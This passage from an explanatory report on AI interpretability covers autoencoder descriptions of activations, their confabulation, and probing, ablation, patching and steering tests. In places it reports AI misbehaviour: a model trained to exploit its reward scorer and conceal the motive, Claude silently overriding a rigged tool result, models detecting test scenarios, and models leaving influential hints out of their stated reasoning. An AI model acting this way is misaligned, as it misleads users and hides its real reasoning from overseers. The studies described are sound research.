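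A private code or a random exchange of descriptions could hardly produce this result. The word "mouse" led the reconstructor to a direction that made the model write about mice, so the description and the model's behaviour are connected through the word's ordinary meaning. But the direction may have encouraged the word "mouse" without changing any plan, so the researchers tried an edit that didn't mention the intended output. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model kept giving even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence in principle, but the behaviour was fragile and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

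A successful edit also supports only the claims it changed. The description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also quoted a line that isn't in the prompt, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer".

### Invented details

The white jacket is a confabulation, a fluent but false claim in an explanation about the input or the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in NLA descriptions against the original text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

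The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore looked for themes and repetition. Like the oracles' agreement, repetition is useful evidence but not proof, because neighbouring activations are often similar and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

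They also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting false claims on a related subject had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest.

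Lek and colleagues found even more confabulation in openly available NLAs. They had a language model split each description into claims and check them against the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave the rapper Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

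This example suggests why training doesn't remove such mistakes. An invented name still indicates that a name belongs there, so the reconstructor produces an ĥ closer to h than it would with no name.

The figures of 76% to 93% are the shares of claims that the source text doesn't back up. They aren't quite error rates, because a correct statement about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported. The judge was also a language model. Still, a user would be badly mistaken to assume that most statements in these descriptions came from her conversation.

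When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's researchers reported that it stayed flat. The two teams used different models and different judges, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Neither team found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful.

Their results also complicate Denamganaï's experiment, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues reported that 93% of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the target model Denamganaï also used, were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was already false, the experiment compared two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original. The 60.2% may therefore be weaker evidence about the reconstructor's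 ability to recognize the truth than it appears.

Lek and colleagues propose a different training method, Flow-NLA, to reduce confabulation. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single best guess at the activation, so it can fail to use information in the description. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and the description narrows this to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the best single guess doesn't improve. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. The description "left or right" then helps, because the noisy copy can show which of the two is closer.

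| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. This is progress, but most claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee that claims are supported.

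### Claims about what the model is thinking

Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking it against the conversation, but they have no such record of what a model was thinking. The confabulation rates above therefore don't apply to statements about a model's beliefs or intentions, which could be confabulated more or less often.

Anthropic's researchers faced this problem when they used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers couldn't check whether the model believed this, so they checked whether such descriptions appeared where they expected them. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*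 (2026), reports that they appeared on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The descriptions tended to become less frequent when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

The pattern shows that the descriptions depend on something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. A model might represent "this reads like an exam question" without drawing any conclusion from it. The verbalizer, which learned to write about what models are "thinking", could describe both states in the same words.

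The descriptions can also miss what they are supposed to find. On the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the text did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. A description that doesn't mention something is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent, as is a named feature that doesn't activate.

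An NLA can also miss things because of the layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it does so. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model sometimes revealed this motive, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's odd habits but not the motive.

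Some of what a verbalizer writes may not come from the target model. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the target's. A description may therefore credit the target with a fact that only the verbalizer has learned. This is hard to rule out for NLAs, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and shares most of its assumptions.

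### What reaches the user

Developers can treat NLA descriptions as leads to check, as they do with roughly named features. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, so researchers suspected faulty training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. In the experiment with the secretive version of Haiku, automated investigators with an NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while those without an NLA found it less than 3% of the time. These success rates are low, and the researchers check important findings by other means, as they did when Claude ignored a tool's wrong result.

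End users would see the text without any of this. Imagine that the support chatbot comes with a panel that describes its activations, and the woman who plans to stop her medication reads the following:

*User announces a decision about medication. Mentions advice from Dr Patel. Assistant reluctant to contradict a confident speaker, preparing a supportive reply.*

She can check two of the three statements herself, because she knows that she announced a decision and never mentioned a Dr Patel. She can't check the statement that matters, the one about reluctance, which would give her a reason to distrust the chatbot's encouragement. All three have the same confident tone, and she couldn't work out which to believe from an FVE of 0.7 for the NLA.

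The parts she can check may mislead her about the rest. If the panel describes her conversation accurately, she may assume it is equally accurate about the chatbot's motives, though these are different kinds of claim and only one has a known error rate. If she notices the invented doctor, she may dismiss the whole description, including a theme that is right. A researcher would check whether the reluctance recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Doing this for every user would take a lot of computation, since an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

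How companies present these tools will also influence what people believe. Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and describes NLAs there as a method that "does speak for itself". Further down, it warns clearly that descriptions can be wrong, that claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify, and that its researchers look for corroboration before fully trusting a finding. Šekrst and Geld worry that people who read only the announcement, or news reports based on it, will treat a description as testimony from the model. They also fear that a regulator could take the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

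That concern is reasonable, but Šekrst and Geld argue for it without testing it on readers. The readers in this section's experiments were researchers or language models, so the results don't show how a patient or a customer would respond. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of text. The chart guides in the study by Truss and colleagues raised users' trust, and the supporting details in the one by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues made people rely more on answers, even wrong ones. Fluent text that claims to reveal a chatbot's thoughts would probably have a similar effect. The planted-fault experiment from the previous section could test this, with NLA descriptions in place of the charts.

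Better displays might help in the meantime. Šekrst and Geld suggest putting statements that identify an activation and statements that explain its role in separate fields, marking untested explanations as hypotheses, and reporting how often the checkable claims are false. A company could also hide any claim that the conversation contradicts, which would remove the mention of Dr Patel. Showing only claims that the conversation supports would go too far. The woman already knows what she wrote, and the panel would omit the statement about the chatbot's reluctance, because nothing in the conversation can confirm it.

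## Testing whether the model uses what the explanation names

A developer with access to the model can test whether the activation described as "reluctant" affected the support chatbot's reply to the woman. The developer changes the activation, has the chatbot answer again and compares the two replies. Researchers call this an intervention. If the chatbot now questions the plan to stop the medication, the activation affected the reply. If it gives the same encouragement, the description may still be true of the activation, but there is no evidence that it explains the reply.

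### Present but not used

An activation with a weight of zero, like the one for the patient's sex in the first section, is especially misleading when it correlates with something the model does use. A made-up loan model shows why. For each applicant, h₁ is her income in units of $10,000, and h₂ is 1 if her postcode is in the north of the city and 2 if it is in the south. The model approves a loan when the score

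s = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ − 4

is above zero. It therefore approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 and ignores postcodes. Ten people apply.

| District | Incomes (thousands of dollars) | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| North | 62, 55, 48, 43, 31 | 4 of 5 |
| South | 46, 37, 33, 28, 22 | 1 of 5 |

A probe trained on these activations identifies the district of all ten applicants. If a developer sets h₂ to zero for everyone, no decision changes.

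An explanation that names postcode would still look convincing, because the rule "approve the north, refuse the south" matches eight of the ten decisions. The southern applicant who earns $37,000 might conclude that she should move, when she needs to earn a little over $3,000 more. An auditor might order the lender to delete postcodes from the model. The lender could comply without changing any decisions, and the gap between the districts would remain because it comes from income.

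Real models can also carry information they don't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They found that how well a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much BERT needed it for its task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites similar work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can accurately read properties that a model doesn't need at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

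A model's activations can even contain the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. Probes can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping certain activations changed the count, although probes could read little from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer.

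### Removing a feature

The most direct test is to remove the feature, which researchers call ablation. For an SAE feature with value f and direction d, the software subtracts its contribution from the activation h and lets the later layers run as usual:

new h = h − f × d

If the output changes, it depended on something in what the software removed.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used removal to check a truthfulness probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true/false questions deceptively. Then they ranked SAE features twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

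Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. A display based on this probe could therefore change noticeably while the model kept giving the same answers.

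The difference between the two groups is smaller than those figures suggest. The researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them. When they chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

Removal can miss a feature that mattered, because other parts of the network may compensate. Let h₄ be savings, also in units of $10,000, and suppose the lender uses whichever is larger:

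s = max(h₁, h₄) − 4

An applicant with $60,000 in income and $50,000 in savings scores 2. If the developer removes income, the score falls to 1 and the applicant still gets the loan. If she removes savings instead, the decision is again the same. She could wrongly conclude that neither matters, although removing both would lead to a refusal.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this kind of compensation in language models, where disabling one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later parts make up the other 0.3. Compensation varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the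 head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda doubted that it had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think it does. They argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in an emergency but were already pushing against the removed part. They describe a part's contribution to the answer as

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the upstream signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the contribution is −1.5 normally and +0.5 after the removal. The part seems to have come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

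In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream directions had a reliable slope of this kind, and 52 of those 68 pushed against the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. But the task was narrow, and the researchers had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the rule may not cover the compensation that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text. The results still give developers a reason to weaken a feature gradually as well as delete it.

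Removing features can also leave a model's answer unchanged without any compensation, if the remaining activations still contain the same information. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Removing a feature that responded to a particular name weakened the model's preference for that name. But when Munigety removed 15 such features at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Those 15 features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the rest may also have contained the name.

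The opposite mistake is also possible, since removal can create an activation that the model never encounters in use. In another version of the loan model, the score is

s = h₁ − 4 − 10 × ReLU(0.5 − h₂)

where ReLU again turns negative values into zero. The last term is zero for every real applicant, because h₂ is always 1 or 2. When the developer sets h₂ to zero, the term takes 5 off the score and the model refuses everyone in the table. Postcode now appears to decide every loan, though it has never affected a real applicant. Rushing and Nanda found a milder version of this problem. Replacing a head's output with zeros can disturb the step that rescales activations, and sometimes this *raises* the score of the correct word even though the head was supporting it.

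Deleting the named feature may also delete other information. Since income helps to predict postcode, a probe for "north" might learn the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is mostly income. The northern applicant who earns $55,000 has the activation (5.5, 1). Deleting everything along the probe's direction leaves (2.46, 3.28), and the original loan model refuses her because the activation has lost much of the information about her income. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control in which Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions, which shows how much damage any deletion would do. This control wouldn't reveal that the probe's direction combines income with postcode, so the developer should also check whether a probe can still read income after the deletion.

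### Swapping in an activation from another input

Patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. The developer takes the refused applicant who earns $37,000 in the south and replaces her h₂ with that of the northern applicant who earns $62,000. The model still refuses. When the developer replaces h₁ instead, the model approves. Income, not postcode, therefore accounts for the different decisions on these two people. Patching also avoids the false alarm from setting h₂ to zero, because real applicants have h₂ values of 1 and 2.

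The choice of the second input matters. If the developer had copied both activations, the decision would have changed, but she wouldn't have known which one was responsible. Real activations are seldom separated as neatly as h₁ and h₂. Copied values that are each natural may still form an unnatural combination, for example if an X-ray with no tube receives the "drain" activation from another scan. Compensation also remains a problem, as it occurred in Rushing and Nanda's main experiments, which replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text.

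Percentages from patching measure what happens when one part of the model changes alone, so they aren't shares of responsibility that add up to 100%. Munigety ran GPT-2 on pairs of prompts with different names and copied activations from one to the other. Patching one attention head restored 102% of the preference for the right name, while patching another moved the preference in the wrong direction.

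Researchers have also often used patching to find where a language model stores a fact. In a version called causal tracing, they scramble the subject of "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one group of layers and see how much of the probability returns. Editing the model's weights at the layers identified this way seemed a natural way to change the fact.

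*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facts are easier to edit at the layers where causal tracing locates them, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At the layer developers usually edited, facts were slightly harder to change when causal tracing located them there more strongly (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

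Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is. But edits worked well at every layer they tried except the last, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Adding a feature

Steering strengthens a feature or adds it where it was absent, as TalkTuner's controls do. This can show that the feature is able to change the output, but not that it did so in the case being explained.

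Let h₃ be 1 if the lender has a fraud alert for the applicant and 0 otherwise, with an alert lowering the score by 5. Setting h₃ to 1 for the applicant who earns $62,000 lowers her score from 2.2 to −2.8, so fraud alerts can cause refusals. But the applicant who earns $28,000 has no alert, and the model refused her because of her income. "Fraud alert" would be a false explanation of that decision, even though the feature has the right name and a large effect. Similarly, making the support chatbot more agreeable by adding "reluctance" wouldn't show that it had been reluctant with the woman.

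Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit may establish little. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and chose the 16 heads from which a probe could best distinguish truthful and untruthful answers. Steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads with the same method usually did little. This difference looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

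Then they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edits to random heads were often as good as those to the chosen heads, and both were about as good as training the whole model to be truthful. Of 24 heads they tried one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and truthfulness was hard to detect with a probe in any of the five. A developer who keeps adjusting an edit until it works has therefore learned very little about what the model was doing before. These results don't make ordinary steering worthless, because an optimized edit has much more freedom than a push in one direction.

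Comparing an edit with a random one of the same size helps show whether its effect comes only from disrupting the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison in the experiment where they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of Claude's activations. Their edit produced more odd numbers than a random one, and every answer was still a number, so disruption alone didn't explain the change.

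### Substituting the reconstruction

A developer can also test a whole dictionary of features at once by replacing the activation a with the autoencoder's approximation â and checking whether the model behaves as before. If it doesn't, the features have left out or distorted something the model uses.

Passing this test is little evidence that the model uses any one feature. An SAE with separate features for income and postcode would reconstruct the loan model's activations perfectly, so replacing the activations with the reconstruction would leave every decision the same, even though the model never uses postcode.

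Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the substitution into a certificate. They measure loss in bits, which reflect how poorly a model predicts the next token. Guessing at random from the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B costs 16.97 bits. Their upper limit on the original model's loss is, in words,

loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss caused by the reconstruction + a penalty for features missing from the calibration data + a margin for limited data

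The certificate is informative if this total is lower than the loss from guessing. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms are about 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, so more data can bring the total down towards 7.2. At layer 16, these three terms alone exceed the 16.97 bits from guessing, so no amount of data would make the certificate informative.

| Layer | Same top prediction as the original model | Lowest possible total (bits) | Text samples needed |
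|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 26.29 | never certified |
| 16 | 18.1% | 17.05 | never certified |
| 20 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

The sample sizes are for a stricter version of the certificate with a larger margin. One prompt in the paper states that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist, and ends "Therefore, Mira is not completely". The original model continues with "silent". It does the same with the reconstruction at layer 24, but produces an exclamation mark with the reconstruction at layer 12. An explanation built from the features at layer 12 would describe a version of the model that doesn't complete this sentence correctly.

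The word "certified" could easily mislead a buyer. Layer 20 can get a certificate even though the substituted model agrees with the original on the most likely next token only about a third of the time. The certificate requires only that the substituted model do better than guessing, which is far less than most people would expect from a faithful explanation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it covers only prediction, not the meaning or causal role of features. They also kept a fixed number of features per input, which the autoencoders may not have been trained to do, so some reconstructions could be worse than necessary. The results for GPT-2 varied much less between layers, which is a reason to run the test on the particular model and dictionary behind an explanation.

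### The tool that returned 492

Attribution graphs deal with a single output. They show which features appear to have contributed to it and how those features influenced one another. Their software usually estimates the effects from gradients, because intervening on thousands of features one at a time would take too long. A simple estimate of a feature's contribution is

contribution = a × ∂y/∂a

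where a is the feature's value and y is the output.

One example comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored tool results that were wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked Claude to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt indicated that users couldn't see the tool's output and included an instruction to report results accurately. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

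The researchers first read NLA descriptions of Claude's activations, which suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and later went back to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect only where Claude wrote the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude was registering the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

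They then made an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem, before any tool had run. Claude's final answer drew on both this early result and the tool's 492, but more on the early result. The graph supported the account the descriptions had suggested.

This is good evidence that Claude had calculated the answer in advance, because the two methods produce their results in very different ways. It doesn't settle whether Claude was being deceptive, since the graph shows how Claude arrived at 491 rather than 492 but not its motive. The graph is also an estimate. A more direct test would be to weaken the "ends with 91" features before the final answer and see whether Claude switches to 492. Another would be to copy in activations from a problem with a different answer.

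The user received the right number but a misleading impression of its source. She had asked Claude to calculate it with the tool, presumably because she trusted code more than Claude's mental arithmetic. On a harder problem, Claude could ignore the tool's correct result in the same way and give her its own wrong answer.

Gradient estimates can be wrong because they describe the effect of a very small change. In the loan model that uses the larger of income and savings, the gradient for income is 1, so the formula gives income all 6 points and predicts that removing it would lower the score from 2 to −4. The real score would be 1, because the model would use savings instead. A graph made of SAE features also has the faults of those features. If the label "ends with 91" were wrong, the graph's explanation could be false even if its arrows were accurate.

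### Finding features and predicting their effects

The gradient is still a much better guide to a feature's effect than the discovery scores that developers often use to find features. A discovery score measures how a feature's activity varies with the model's behaviour across many prompts, without changing anything inside the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared the two in four language models.

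In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the highest discovery score hardly changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the answer less likely. An explanation that listed only the top few features would have named one with almost no influence and left out one that mattered more. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the pattern, but the same pattern appears in their overall results.

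For removals that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a probe. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because of how the researchers scored it. It read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere, and those predictions counted as wrong. A probe that reads every position would have done better, but Guo and colleagues found that probes on averaged positions still overstated the effects.

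The gradients predicted the effect of steering well when the change was small and fairly well when it was as large as the feature's highest natural value. At five times that value, the estimate was off by more than half its size for most features. A demonstration that turns a feature up far beyond its normal range is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does on an ordinary input.

Munigety's results suggest repeating the intervention test on new wordings. When the sentences were rephrased or contained unfamiliar words, the name features often still fired as before but had much less effect on the answer. A feature that passed the test on one set of prompts may therefore still appear in a display for other prompts where it has little effect. These results come from one small model, but developers could easily run the extra check.

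### Eight experts with a slider

Interventions can also be part of the explanation that a person uses. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for debugging CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The tool listed SAE features by their estimated contribution to a prediction. A slider then let the user change a feature's value a according to

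new a = a × (1 + m)

where m runs from −1, which removes the feature, to 1, which doubles it.

The participants worked on two faults. In one, text written over an image made CLIP misclassify it. In the other, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman moved the prediction towards a lower-status job. Participants first studied the list of features without the slider, then used the slider to try to correct the predictions.

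All eight participants corrected both faults, mostly by suppressing a suspicious feature. In interviews after using the slider, six based their trust on how the model had responded rather than on whether the explanation seemed plausible. One participant had earlier put great trust in the explanations because they matched what he or she saw, but after using the slider valued being able to check whether the prediction changed.

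This is a better reason for trust, though the study doesn't show that the resulting trust was warranted. Both faults were easy to see and everyone fixed them, so the study had no case where the slider led people to a wrong conclusion. Participants always used the slider after the plain list, so practice may account for part of the change. One participant fixed the text problem after four attempts without recognizing it or finding the responsible feature, so people can evidently fix an output without understanding what went wrong.

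Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another compared it to retraining. Someone who believes she has changed the weights may expect the fault to be gone from every image, when she has only changed one prediction. Three participants did point out that correcting individual cases doesn't show that a fix will generalize, and three worried about side effects on other features.

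### What the tests cost and who can use them

The amount of computation these tests need varies widely. Munigety ran all the GPT-2 experiments on an ordinary processor in about 20 minutes, but GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters. One of the Llama dictionaries has 131,072 features, and removing each one separately would take that many runs for a single input. A gradient gives an estimate for every feature with one backward pass per prompt. It therefore makes sense to use gradients to make a shortlist and then intervene on the features that the explanation will name. Certificates need thousands of text samples, but the developer can reuse the result until the model or the dictionary changes.

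Access is usually a bigger obstacle than computing time. All these tests require reading or changing the model's activations, so a hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server can't run them. The vendor or an auditor with access to the model can. Because a vendor could report only the edits that worked, the auditor would need to see which inputs the vendor tested, how strong the changes were and what happened with random features.

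The loan applicant can't intervene on h₂, but if the lender lets her resubmit the form with a different postcode and the same income, she can still test the claim about postcode. This works because postcode is a field on the form. No field corresponds to a chatbot's reluctance or to an answer that Claude calculated in advance, so someone has to test the model itself to check claims about them.

Users can understand the result of a test they couldn't run, provided someone puts it in plain language. "Attribution of feature 2: 0.00" would mean little to the applicant. The lender could instead tell her that when it replaced the model's record of her postcode with one from the north, the decision stayed the same, and when it then replaced her income of $37,000 with $46,000, the model approved the loan.

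## Choosing an explanation for a given user and decision

That short statement about postcode and income gives a refused applicant something she can act on, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to repair the model or an auditor who wonders whether the lender ran the test.

### A developer looking for a fault

The developer of the support chatbot wants to know why it encouraged a woman to stop taking her medication, and what to change so that it stops doing this. The developer can rerun the conversation, search the training data and test any idea she has. An explanation that is often wrong can still save her time if it is quick to check.

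She might begin with the chatbot's stated reasoning, the step-by-step text that many language models write before they answer. It is already in English and needs no access to activations, but it can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, 11 models tested in December 2025 mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235b, which completed very few trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%).

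The 20.7% is a share of all trials with a hint, including those where the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report, so it doesn't mean that models conceal four influences in five. The results for different kinds of hint are more worrying. Models followed hints about a user's opinion most often, 45.5% of the time. They mentioned these hints 43.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for hints that cited an authority such as a textbook. A user who confidently announces a decision is giving a hint about their opinion, so the developer shouldn't expect the chatbot's reasoning to mention it.

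Telling the models to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%. But it also led them to report hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none, lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, and made the models follow the hints more often. Mehta argues that models notice hints and choose not to report them, because in 99.4% of cases they said yes when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any. That is a leading question, and models that report hints where there are none might say yes even if they had noticed none. The scoring also relied on keywords such as "hint" and "metadata". If the control trials used the same rule, a reply that there were no hints could have counted as a report of one.

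Activation readings are most useful to the developer where the model's stated reasoning gives no explanation. Named features and written descriptions of activations have led researchers to mislabelled sentences and badly translated training data that they weren't looking for. The developer can confirm a lead by changing the activation and rerunning the conversation. Even some strong critics accept this use. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want the field to stop offering users explanations of black boxes, but they call the tools useful for tasks like debugging.

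When the developer already suspects a cause, sorting the errors is usually quicker and needs no activations. She can compare how the chatbot replies to confident and hesitant versions of the same message, much as researchers compared a classifier's results on patients with and without chest drains.

### A clinician deciding whether to accept one output

The radiologist has a score of 0.93 and has to decide whether to believe it for this patient. A heatmap can show her where to look, which helps if she can judge that spot herself, though studies with clinicians have had mixed results. With a tested reading such as "this score came mainly from the chest drain", she would know to ignore the score, but she still wouldn't know whether the lung has collapsed.

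In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had similar confidence scores.

A score can be well calibrated overall but too high for one group of patients and too low for another. Suppose 100 scans score 0.80 and 80 of those patients have a collapsed lung. Sixty of the scans show a drain, and 42 of those patients (70%) have a collapse, compared with 38 of the 40 patients (95%) whose scans show no drain. The radiologist can see the drain herself, so she would learn more from a display that gave the classifier's record separately for the two groups than from the score.

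Another option is to give her arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high school graduates, using questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who could follow an explanation but would mostly be unable to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

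The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, and arguments for and against the answer. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
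|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust and tied for the highest accuracy. But the table doesn't support all the paper's claims. The group with no explanation had the highest false trust, although according to the introduction, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. The abstract describes traces as persuasive but not informative, yet they raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, as an informative explanation should.

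The advantage of the two-sided explanation could also be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons. If the two-sided explanation had no effect, a difference as large as that between 54.2% and 46.9% would still occur about three times in ten, even treating the judgements as independent. The false-trust rates also depend on the AI being wrong half the time. If it were right on 90% of questions and people behaved as they did with the two-sided explanation, false trust would be about 7%.

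Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. When they rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7% correctly.

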